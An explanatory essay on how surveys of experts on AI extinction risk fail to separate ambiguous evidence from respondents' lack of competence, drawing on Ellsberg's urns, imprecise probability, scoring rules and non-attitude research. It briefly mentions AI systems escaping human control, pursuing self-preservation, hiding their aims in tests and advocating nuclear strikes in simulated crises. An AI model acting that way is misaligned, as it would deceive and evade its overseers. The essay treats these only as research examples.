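# Telling ambiguous evidence from lack of competence in surveys of experts on AI risk

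## What an uncertain answer can mean

In surveys on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers ask AI scientists, economists or professional forecasters when machines will reach a given level of ability and how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe. Most respondents give that likelihood as a single percentage. A middling percentage can come from someone who knows the evidence and finds it inconclusive, or from someone who has no basis for an opinion, and the two look the same in the results.

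In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers a widely reported question: what is the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? Three people might all answer 50%.

Three experts could each answer 50% to a survey question about AI risk for different reasons. Ruth has worked on AI risk for ten years. She sees strong arguments that advanced AI would escape human control and strong arguments that it would not, gives them about equal weight, and would object if a colleague tried to talk her down to 30%. Tomas has read the same papers but thinks they are too speculative to support any particular number. He enters 50 because the form won't accept a blank, and would be just as willing to enter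 10 or 80. Lena is a computer scientist who works on image compression. She has never considered whether AI could end the human species, and picks the middle of the scale to get to the next page.

The survey's organisers allow for people like Lena. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they also ask how much thought respondents have given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the lowest answer carries the example "I can't remember thinking about this". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, who gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. That average doesn't show how many of them were like Ruth, Tomas or Lena.

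### Ambiguity and ordinary risk

Ruth and Tomas differ in the way two coins might. One is an ordinary coin that has landed heads in about half of ten thousand tosses. The other is visibly bent and has never been tossed. A sensible person might put the chance of heads at 50% for both. Suppose each coin is then tossed ten times and lands heads nine times. The ordinary coin has had a lucky run, and its chance of heads is still about 50%. For the bent coin, those ten tosses are nearly all the evidence. Someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should now put the chance of heads at (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 83%. Someone who began by assuming that a bend seldom matters much would give a lower number, and ten tosses are too few to prove either of them wrong.

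Uncertainty about the ordinary coin is risk, because the evidence fixes the probability even though the outcome is unknown. The bent coin is a case of ambiguity, meaning that the evidence does not fix a single probability, even for someone who knows all of it. An honest description gives a range from a lower to an upper probability.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg argued that reasonable people treat the two states differently. He described one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people he questioned did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred the known urn whether they were betting on red or on black. No probability fits those choices. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and preferring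 it for black implies the same for black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Ellsberg gathered these responses informally, though he cited an almost identical experiment by John Chipman that supported them.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses arithmetic to make the same point about survey answers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Lohn splits an expert's view into three shares that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The probability is the first share divided by the sum of the first two. Ruth's shares are roughly 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and Tomas's are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so both get a probability of 50%.

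### Competence and non-attitudes

However, Lohn's shares do not separate Tomas from Lena. He suggests estimating the share of ignorance by asking what fraction of the necessary information the expert knows. He also lets an analyst who considers an expert only 30% reliable move 70% of the weight to ignorance. The share of ignorance therefore covers both evidence that nobody has and evidence that the respondent never read.

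Ellsberg uses the word just as broadly, calling ambiguity "a subjective variable". In one of his examples, an American who has never heard of cricket has to gamble heavily on England beating Australia. The match is ambiguous to the American in Ellsberg's sense, but a regular follower of the game could name decent odds, so the American could learn them with a phone call. With a bent coin that nobody has tossed, there is no one better informed to call. Anyone who wants to learn from a survey needs to use "ambiguity" only for a property of the evidence, and a separate word for what the American lacks.

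Competence means having the knowledge and skill to judge the particular question asked, which a related job or degree does not guarantee. Grace and colleagues describe their own respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and found nobody unfamiliar with machine-learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as self-preservation, and many arguments for extinction risk depend on it. Knowing the term is a crude test of competence, though, because someone can have thought the idea through without learning its name. The safety researchers in the sample also knew less than their colleagues about some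 standard machine-learning methods. Field relied on respondents' ratings of their own familiarity, so the figures show felt competence, meaning how knowledgeable people believe they are.

Lena's 50% is a non-attitude, an answer that a respondent with no opinion makes up on the spot. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), which compared the same Americans' answers in successive waves of an election study and found only low correlations between one wave and the next. Non-attitudes and incompetence often go together, but a person can hold a firm view for twenty years without the knowledge to back it, and a specialist with no opinion on a new question can work out a competent answer in an hour.

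### Four situations

A survey has to establish whether the evidence is clear or ambiguous and whether the respondent can judge it. These two questions give four possible situations, and researchers should record something different in three of them.

| | Evidence fixes a probability | Evidence is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent is competent | One probability, with the main reasons for it | A range, with a note of which evidence is missing or in conflict |
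| Respondent is not competent | "I don't know" or "outside my field", and no number in the expert total | The same entry, since this respondent cannot tell that the evidence is ambiguous |

Evidence can be clear and still support 50%, as it does for the ordinary coin. The bottom row has the same entry twice because Lena cannot know which column she is in. Only competent respondents can tell, and Ruth and Tomas disagree. She thinks the evidence supports a number and he does not. Their disagreement fits Ellsberg's description of an ambiguous situation, whose signs include widely differing expectations and low confidence. But a panel made up entirely of Lenas might show the same signs, so researchers can take disagreement as evidence of ambiguity only after they have checked competence.

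In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, Ravnum, Zimmer and colleagues (2012) asked specialists to rate their confidence in current knowledge on dozens of points about two flame retardants, using five boxes from "very high" to "very low". On studies of women exposed to one of the chemicals, 10 of the 22 who answered ticked "very low". Some probably meant that hardly any such studies exist, but a chemist who never reads epidemiology could have ticked the same box. The experts complained afterwards that the form had no box for "out of my expertise" or "I don't know", a distinction they considered very important.

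### Unclear questions

A third reason an answer can be uninformative is that the respondent cannot tell what the researchers mean. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey specified no mechanism for extinction and was unclear about what the AI could do and when. Lohn adds that people do not agree on how much destruction counts as existential. Suppose an expert would say 90% if "disempowerment" includes handing most decisions to machines, and 10% if it means something close to extinction. If she cannot tell which meaning the researchers intend, she may well answer 50%, even though she is competent and has a definite view on both readings.

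Grace and colleagues tried three versions of the extinction question on randomly chosen groups and got medians of 5% or 10%, so modest rewording does not seem to change answers much, though all three versions kept the phrase about disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a tighter question. It counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, and it asks for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the question had left the speed of progress open, two experts who agreed on both forecasts could have given answers a factor of five apart because they assumed different speeds. Lena could still type 50 in reply to a precisely worded question.

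### Why the difference matters

The remedy for an uncertain answer depends on its cause. If the wording is unclear, researchers can rewrite the question. If the respondents have non-attitudes, researchers need to ask other people. Ambiguous evidence is harder to address because no better respondents exist. The remaining options are to gather more evidence or to take precautions without it.

The flame-retardant panel shows what that second kind of decision involves. Every expert wanted more research. Most also favoured restricting the chemicals immediately, partly because they thought it unethical to expose a whole population to a substance with unknown toxic effects. A minority wanted better data before any drastic step, and opponents of action pointed out that nobody had shown the substitutes to be safer. These arguments make sense only if scientists in general lacked the answers. If the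 organisers had simply invited the wrong scientists, the sensible response would have been to consult toxicologists.

Averaging removes the information needed to choose between these responses. Suppose six people on a panel of ten have never thought about the question and write 50%, while four specialists agree on 2%. The mean is 30.8% and the median is 50%, but none of the specialists believes either figure. Averages also mislead about ambiguity. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. He shows that, in principle, both groups could find the case for catastrophe equally strong and differ only over the case against it and how much remains unknown. The average of their answers, about 13%, describes neither group and doesn't show where they disagree.

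AI Impacts has a reasonable defence of collecting such numbers anyway. It argues that every policy on AI rests on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unstated guess. It also advises readers to treat the results as rough estimates. But this defence depends on respondents being relatively well-informed, and a bare percentage doesn't show how competent they are.

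### Why AI risk is a hard case

In many fields, researchers can check an expert's judgments against past outcomes. Lohn gives the example of computer intrusions, which happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, so researchers have no track record on the question itself from which to judge either the evidence or the expert's skill.

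Knowledge of the subject also goes out of date quickly. A Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed on 10 June 2026 asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The order did not meet the survey's definition, because the models had already been released, but it changed the context in which anyone would answer the question.

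The relevant knowledge is also spread over several disciplines. Lohn mentions an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from that result requires judging how real crises develop and how far leaders would defer to a machine, which are questions more for historians and political scientists than for programmers. No credential covers the whole subject. Field accepted a year of postgraduate work in a machine-learning role, or a single peer-reviewed paper, as a qualification. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected in Scientific American that they had left out the conferences devoted to AI and ethics.

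Researchers in other fields with thin evidence use expert elicitation, a more demanding method than the mass survey. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as seeking carefully reasoned judgments from experts about something uncertain in their own field, often as probability distributions. Knol and colleagues, in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, recommend it when policy must be made before the evidence is conclusive. Ravnum and colleagues, for example, gave their specialists a background document and a diagram of causes and effects, then brought eight of them together in a workshop, where they cleared up misreadings of the questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports an elicitation on AI in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds.

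In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for doing the science, and asks on which topics anyone has knowledge that provides a basis for prediction. For the flame retardants, the organisers could choose people who had published on those two chemicals, but nobody has an equivalent list of experts on human extinction caused by AI.

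## How imprecise probability represents ambiguous evidence

Tomas thinks the literature on AI catastrophe doesn't support any particular probability, and he can't convey that by typing a single number. Imprecise probability would let him answer with a set or range of probabilities instead. The best-known argument for allowing such answers uses Ellsberg's two urns. Ellsberg's single-urn example shows more exactly what a range adds.

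### One urn, three colours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn that holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays on red to one that pays on blue. Many of the same people also prefer a bet that pays on blue or yellow to one that pays on red or yellow. If r, b and y are the chances of drawing each colour, the first preference implies that r is greater than b. The second implies that b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r. No numbers satisfy both conditions.

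In each of the popular bets, the player can work out the chance of winning: 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for blue or yellow. Ellsberg regarded such choices as deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple decision rule could describe them. *On a Generalized Form of Subjective Probability* (Bowater and Guzmán-Pantoja, 2018) cites experiments from 1961, 1964 and 1989 that support his claim about the two urns. Some later experiments found the pattern less common. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer a less flattering explanation, that people suspect anyone offering a bet on an unknown urn has an advantage over them.

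### Lower and upper probability

A player who keeps every opinion that fits the facts about the urn has a set of probability functions, each assigning a probability to every colour. They all assign one third to red. The probability of blue ranges from 0 to two thirds across the set, and yellow gets the remainder. Philosophers sometimes picture the set as a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion.

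The lower probability of an event is the infimum of the committee members' probabilities, the largest number that none of them falls below. The upper probability is the supremum, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. These are usually just the lowest and highest probabilities on the committee, but some committees have no lowest one. For example, if someone is sure that a coin can land heads but has no idea how rarely, their committee has members at 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The lower probability of heads is then 0, even though no member assigns it 0.

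The upper probability of an event always equals one minus the lower probability that it won't happen. At least 30 of the 90 marbles are not blue, so the lower probability of "not blue" is one third and the upper probability of blue is two thirds. The choices of Ellsberg's players make sense if they judge each bet by its lower probability. They then prefer red (one third) to blue (zero), and blue or yellow (two thirds) to red or yellow (one third).

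Experts can also give ranges when they have definite opinions about each event separately. Suppose an expert puts a 60% chance on AI systems planning better than people by some date, and a 70% chance on governments failing to agree on limits by then, but has no evidence about whether one makes the other likelier. The chance of both can't exceed 60%, the lower of the two. It can't be below 30%, because the two chances add up to 130% and so must overlap by at least 30 percentage points. Multiplying them gives 42%, but that assumes the two are independent. The expert has no grounds for assuming this, so the answer should be a range of 30% to 60%.

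A set of probabilities can also represent a panel of experts. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both regard the events as independent. The first expert then puts the probability of both events at 1/9, and the second puts it at 4/9. Averaging their probabilities gives 1/2 for each event and 5/18 for both. Independence would require 1/4, so the average implies a dependence between the events that neither expert believes in. Keeping both experts' probabilities in the set, without averaging them, avoids this.

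### Buying and selling prices

Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) interprets the two numbers as prices for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. The lower probability is the highest price at which a person would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it.

Suppose a bent coin's shape suggests a chance of heads somewhere between 30% and 70%, and a ticket pays $100 if the coin lands heads. Someone with imprecise probabilities covering that range will pay up to $30 for the ticket, because it is worth at least $30 at every probability in the range. They will sell it for $70 or more, because it is worth at most $70 at every probability in the range. At $50 they will neither buy nor sell, because the ticket is worth more than $50 at some of these probabilities and less at others. Someone with a precise probability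 of 50% would buy at any price below $50 and sell at any price above it, so they would find at least one side of the bet acceptable at every price.

The prices also show why the upper probability of heads is one minus the lower probability of tails. A person who sells the heads ticket for $70 loses $30 if the coin lands heads and gains $70 if it lands tails. Buying a tails ticket for $30 has the same result.

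Betting prices depend on the opponent, however. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a bookmaker who must quote prices to a gambler who already knows whether the event happened. If the bookmaker offers to buy at any price above 0 or to sell at any price below 1, the gambler can force a loss. The only safe quote is to buy at 0 and sell at 1, whether the bookmaker has well-founded opinions about the event or none. The psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky found in experiments that how competent people feel also affects how they bet, so a range that researchers infer from bets partly reflects how much the respondent thinks other people know.

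### Balance and weight

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the economist John Maynard Keynes thought that some probabilities could not be given a number. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he also noted that new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but that either way "we have a more substantial basis" for the conclusion. He called this basis the weight of the evidence. The philosopher James Joyce contrasts weight with balance, which is how far the evidence favours one side. The evidence is equally balanced for the ordinary coin and the untossed bent coin, and a probability of 50% measures only that balance.

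A range can also show the weight of the evidence. In the earlier bent-coin example, nine heads in ten tosses gave (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 83%. The extra 1 and 2 work like two imaginary tosses, one heads and one tails, made before the real ones. Before the coin is tossed, there is no reason to assume that even split. Walley proposed using a set that includes every way of dividing the two imaginary tosses between heads and tails.

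| Tosses seen | Lower probability of heads | Upper probability of heads | Single number from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 9 heads in 10 | 9/12 = 75% | 11/12 = 92% | 83% |
| 90 heads in 100 | 90/102 = 88% | 92/102 = 90% | 89% |

From the second row to the third, the evidence grows tenfold. The last column changes very little, but the range shrinks from 17 percentage points to 2. The width of the range still depends on the number of imaginary tosses chosen. With ten instead of two, nine heads in ten real tosses would give a range of 45% to 95%.

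People who prefer single probabilities can still measure the weight of the evidence by how much a probability would change with new evidence, a property that the philosopher Brian Skyrms calls resiliency. After one head, someone who has seen no tosses and starts from the even split goes from 50% to 67%, while someone who has already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses goes from 50% to 50.5% after one more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that resiliency captures this difference, but objects that it can't justify Ellsberg's players, who care about the difference even when they will make only one bet. Resiliency may be enough for interpreting a survey if the researchers ask about it.

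The width of the range is also an imperfect measure of the weight of the evidence. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses have examined the bent coin, and one reports a bias towards heads while the other reports a bias towards tails. There is now more evidence than before, but the range may be just as wide. A wide range can mean that evidence is missing or that it conflicts. More research of any sort may help when evidence is missing, but when it conflicts, someone has to find out why the witnesses disagree.

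### The range from 0 to 1

Suppose Tomas is right that the evidence about AI catastrophe is practically uninformative. His honest answer is then a range of 0 to 100%. Lena has read nothing on the subject, so no probability conflicts with anything she knows, and her honest answer is also 0 to 100%. If a researcher replaces the survey's percentage box with one box for the lower probability and one for the upper, Tomas can express his view, but the researcher still can't tell him apart from Lena.

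Better wording of the two boxes won't remove the problem. A set of probabilities represents what a person should think given the evidence they have, whereas ambiguity concerns all the evidence. Only a competent respondent has all the evidence, so researchers who infer ambiguity from the width of a range are assuming the competence they wanted to measure.

They also can't treat a narrow range as a sign of competence. Lena might write "45% to 55%" because it looks modest, and a specialist might widen a range after reading a study that casts doubt on earlier ones. The philosopher Richard Bradley lists several reasons why people lack exact probabilities, including never having considered the possibility, limited powers of reasoning, ignorance of relevant circumstances, and conflict within the evidence. Of these, only the conflict has to do with the evidence itself. The philosopher Isaac Levi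 similarly separates a person who has a definite degree of belief but can't identify it from a person who has none. Time and careful questioning could help the first person give a number, but would only pressure the second into inventing one.

The full set of probabilities contains more information than the two end points of the range. In the three-colour urn, the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to two thirds, but every member of the committee makes them add up to two thirds. Two people can give the same range for an event and hold different sets, because they connect the event differently to other events. Tomas and Lena both write 0 to 100% for catastrophe, but they may differ on how that range would change if researchers caught an advanced AI system hiding its aims in tests that weren't designed to make it do so. Tomas has read the arguments about what such a finding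 would mean, while Lena hasn't and can only guess that it sounds bad. Being able to say which evidence would move the range, and by how much, is therefore a better sign of competence than the width of the range.

This test has a difficulty that philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose a finding is a hundred times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A committee member who starts at 1% moves to 50%, but one who starts at one in a million moves to about one in ten thousand. If the set contains every probability from 0 to 1, then however strong the finding is, some members start too close to zero for it to move them far, and the range afterwards is still 0 to 100%. Walley accepted this result for complete ignorance and recommended ranges that stop slightly short of the extremes. A range of 1% to 99% would become roughly 50% to 99.99% after the same finding. The range for the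 bent coin could start at 0 to 100% and still narrow because each member's opinion had the strength of only two tosses, which ten real ones outweigh.

So if Tomas says that the right finding would raise his lower probability to 10%, his 0 to 100% was a rounded version of a slightly narrower range. Someone whose range really is 0 to 100% has to say that no finding would change it. That reply isn't a sure sign of ignorance, since a specialist might believe that no obtainable evidence bears on the question. But the specialist should be able to explain why the most obvious kinds of evidence don't.

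Researchers can check whether an expert's probability ranges are consistent with each other. Suppose an expert puts the chance of some finding at 20% to 40%, and the chance of catastrophe at 30% to 50% with the finding and 1% to 5% without it. If any combination of these values is possible, the overall probability of catastrophe is between 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 7%, and 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23%. An expert who also gives an overall range of 0 to 100% has contradicted themselves, and one who gives 40% to 60% has done so more seriously, because that range doesn't overlap with 7% to 23%. Someone good at arithmetic could pass this check without knowing anything about AI, so other specialists would also need to judge whether the named findings are relevant.

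### The case for a single number

Not everyone accepts that a reasonable person can have a range of probabilities for a claim. The philosopher Adam Elga argues against it in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), but he also gives a strong example in its favour. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see what single probability anyone should give to the next object being toothpaste.

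Elga's objection concerns two bets, offered one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. If a person's probability for heads ranges from 0 to 100%, the expected value of each bet ranges from a loss of $10 to a gain of $15, so it seems permissible to decline A, then decline B, and give up the guaranteed $5. A person with a single probability p for heads values A at 15 − 25p dollars and B at 25p − 10 dollars. These values add up to 5, so at least one of the bets has a positive expected value for them. Every member of the committee would also accept at least one bet, but the members disagree about which.

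Several philosophers replied that the fault lies in the decision rule, not the range. Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed to a rule for ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele found that this rule gives odd advice in other cases, and they defend rules that permit refusing both. The objection has little force against a survey, where respondents only describe their beliefs. It matters more to the official who reads the results, because a government that uses a range to refuse each precaution separately may end up with a combination of decisions it would never have chosen.

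Roger White's objection starts from a fair coin and a claim about which you know nothing. White, who knows whether the claim is true, paints over the coin's markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. He then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up. Before you saw this, your probability for heads was exactly 50%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your probability for heads has to match your probability for the claim, which is the whole range from 0 to 100%. Your probability for heads would have widened just as much if the denial had landed face up. Mathematicians call this widening dilation. White finds it absurd that a toss which seems to tell you nothing should replace a precise 50% with this range, especially as you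 knew beforehand that it would.

Defenders reply that the toss does carry information. Anyone who gave the claim a 90% chance would rightly move to 90% for heads, and anyone who gave it 10% would move to 10%. A group of such people would agree on 50% before the toss and disagree widely after it, without anyone making a mistake. The two possible tosses also lead to different sets with the same range, because the members that favour heads after one toss favour tails after the other. These replies make dilation understandable, but it still undermines a guarantee that people with a single probability have. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good implies that they should never expect free information to make their decisions worse. Dilation also confirms that a better-informed person can have the wider range.

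Second-order probability is an alternative way to record the same uncertainty. Instead of listing the possible probabilities, a person assigns weights to them, for example 20% to a low-risk view of AI, 50% to a middling one and 30% to a high-risk one. These weights record more than a range does, because they show which parts of the range the person takes seriously, and the person can update them by Bayes' rule. Wong and Wang (2013), in *Qualitative Measures of Ambiguity*, note that the statistician Leonard Savage dismissed ambiguity as second-order probability.

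Weighting several probabilities has drawbacks as well. If the person multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results, they get a single number, and Ellsberg's players look irrational again. Someone who could not supply one number now has to supply several, and can ask how sure they are of those. The philosopher Jon Williamson uses this regress against ranges too, since nothing obviously justifies their exact end points, and he prefers to stop at one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's pragmatic answer is to use the simplest description that serves the purpose. For telling ambiguity from risk, a single number is too simple and a range is often enough. *Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) proposes a compromise in which a single probability and a range describe two aspects of one vague belief, so a respondent could give a best guess and a range together. None of these formats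 identifies Lena, who can spread her weights evenly, or guess 50% with a range of 0 to 100%.

### Scoring points and ranges

Forecasters who expect to be scored have a reason to think before answering, but only some scoring rules encourage honest answers. Suppose the penalty is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.40 for saying 100%, so they can lower their expected penalty by exaggerating. If the penalty is the square of the gap, as in the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.24 for saying 60%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.40 for saying 100%. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting exactly what they believe always gives forecasters a better expected score, by their own probabilities, than any other report.

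The obvious ways of extending such rules to ranges fail. If the penalty is the squared gap between the outcome and the closest point in the range, a forecaster can avoid any penalty by always answering 0 to 100%. If the penalty is the average of the squared gaps at the two ends, a forecaster who believes 40% to 80% does better by reporting 60%, whether or not the event happens. If it happens, the penalty is 0.20 for the range and 0.16 for the single number. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.40 and 0.36.

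Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that a better design can't solve this, because no continuous rule that gives each forecast a single numerical score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a version in which any rule that never penalises honesty must give every forecast the same score. The reason is that a forecaster may honestly hold the range from 0 to 100%, which expresses total ignorance. Reporting that range must then be at least as good as any other report whichever probability in it is right, including 0 and 100%, so it never scores worse than any other report, whatever happens. A forecaster with a narrower range could always report 0 to 100% instead, so the rule penalises their honesty unless both reports score exactly the same. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson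 and Wheeler use a slightly more general theorem against Joyce, who holds both that accuracy makes beliefs rational and that rational beliefs can be sets of probabilities.

Schervish and colleagues keep the ordinary score and ask which single forecasts a person would be willing to submit under it. If a forecast is acceptable whenever some probability in the person's set makes it the best one, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the set. This works even for sets with gaps, such as a panel with one expert at 20% and another at 80%. But the result depends on how the person makes decisions when they have a range. Someone who wants to minimize the worst expected penalty under the Brier score will say 50% if their range includes 50%, because the penalty for that forecast is 0.25 whatever happens. If their range is 2% to 30%, they will say 30%. A competent and cautious expert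 with a range of 30% to 90% would therefore submit the same 50% as Lena.

Singh and colleagues propose involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose an official must choose a single probability before acting, and will take a weighted average of the two ends of the range. The forecaster receives a share of whatever benefit the official's decision produces. If the official announces equal weights beforehand, a forecaster who believes 40% to 80% gains nothing by lying, but also loses nothing by reporting 50% to 70%, since the official acts on 60% either way. The official therefore announces only the odds of choosing each set of weights, and draws one after seeing the forecast. If the forecaster reports honestly, the official acts on 40% when all the weight falls on the lower end and on 80% when it all falls on the upper end. A forecaster who misreports either end loses on some of the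 draws, so the honest range is the only best report. The 2012 theorem still holds because it covers only rules without a random draw.

The proof assumes that forecasters weigh their own prospects the way the official announces, which someone who dislikes ambiguity may refuse to do. It also requires every probability to have its own best action, so a yes-or-no decision won't work. The rule ensures only that reports are honest, so Lena and Tomas could both truthfully report 0 to 100%. Payment has to wait for the outcome, which is feasible for a question about next year's AI incidents but impossible for one about human extinction.

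## Experiments on "don't know" options

Pollsters have long let people say that they don't know, which is simpler than asking for scored ranges. For decades, researchers have run experiments to test whether people choose this option when they should, almost always by asking the general public about policy.

### Answers that change between interviews

Converse based his idea of non-attitudes on interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. If everyone either has a settled opinion or guesses, only six of the 20 have an opinion. Those six repeat their answer, and so do seven of the 14 who guess, by chance.

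Converse didn't think that people had really changed their minds between interviews. The national totals barely moved, so conversions in one direction would have had to cancel conversions in the other almost exactly. Answers also matched about as well over four years as over two, whereas real changes of mind should accumulate with time. He proposed a "black-and-white" model in which one group never changes its answer and everyone else answers at random. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must be answering at random, so their third answer should bear no relation to their second. On a question about whether the government or private companies should provide housing and electric power, the data fitted the model almost perfectly, and Converse estimated that under 20% of people had a real opinion. The fit was a little worse on the other questions, which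 he attributed to a small group who had changed their minds.

Other political scientists blamed the questions. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen reanalysed the same interviews, estimated the error from vague wording and answer categories, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to it. On this account, most people have a steady opinion but may answer a vague question differently on different days.

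Converse's test of the switchers can't distinguish between these accounts. Suppose nobody guesses, but the question is so vague that each person gives their true opinion only 77% of the time. About 35% of people would then switch sides between two interviews, as they did in his data. Half of the switchers gave their true opinion second and will probably repeat it, while the other half gave it first and will probably go back to it. Overall, exactly half of the switchers would repeat their second answer in the third interview, just as they would if they were guessing at random.

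Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviewed the dispute and found fault with both sides. He argued that vague questions certainly make answers vary, but that this doesn't show that vagueness is the only cause. He also criticized Converse for not making clear how empty an answer has to be to count as a non-attitude. An answer clearly counts if the person has no idea what the question refers to, but it is less clear whether it counts if the person understands the question, has never thought about it, and works out a sincere view on the spot. Smith thought the black-and-white model hid a continuum between these two cases.

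Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that answers can also be unstable because people have conflicting considerations about an issue and answer according to whichever ones come to mind. This could be as true of well-informed people as of ignorant ones.

In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice within a single online survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. When Jenke and King fixed known faults in four questions from a long-running American election study, people changed their answers about as often as before.

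Jenke and King then ran an experiment in which respondents needed no prior opinion. They told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, that Candidate B had a one in four chance, and that nothing else was known. They asked for a vote in each of four contests. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of respondents mixed their votes. Across eight experiments of this kind, about half did something similar. Jenke and King conclude that much of the switching comes from randomness in how people make decisions. The results show that one changed answer is weak evidence about any individual. They don't show that Converse was wrong about an obscure issue like public housing and power, because most of the surveys asked for a choice between two profiles, such as candidates with randomly varied features.

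Asking twice would be an even poorer test in a survey on AI risk. Lena might write 50% one month and 20% the next because she has no opinion, and Tomas might do the same because he thinks the evidence permits either number. Ruth would write 50% both times, but so would someone who knew nothing about the subject and stuck to their first answer.

### Opinions about things that do not exist

Questions about invented topics avoid the dispute over what a changed answer means, because nobody can have an opinion on them beforehand. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, should be repealed. According to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a third of respondents gave a firm opinion. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions".

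Some of those respondents may have expressed a real attitude. A person who distrusts federal legislation could favour repealing nearly any act, and would probably give the same answer a year later, but that answer would reflect an attitude to Washington rather than to the Public Affairs Act. Similarly, a computer scientist who has never considered human extinction could answer 1% out of general optimism about technology. The answer would be sincere and stable but based on no knowledge of the question.

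People also give opinions on real issues without knowing the basic facts. Smith describes Farber's 1956 study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois. Between 14% and 47% of those who could not define a term in a question still had an opinion on it, as did 62% to 83% of those who did not know a basic fact about the issue. People who had the facts wrong offered opinions as often as people who had them right.

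In a Gallup poll from the 1970s, 96% of people had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, but a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced, 8% wrongly thought it was, and only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was. People who thought a balanced budget very important were less likely to know that the budget was in deficit (65%) than those who thought it unimportant (85%).

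These comparisons need care, because people don't need every fact to form a reasonable view. Someone can sensibly want a balanced budget without knowing the size of the deficit. Likewise, a knowledge test for AI specialists would measure competence only if it covered facts that ought to change their survey answers.

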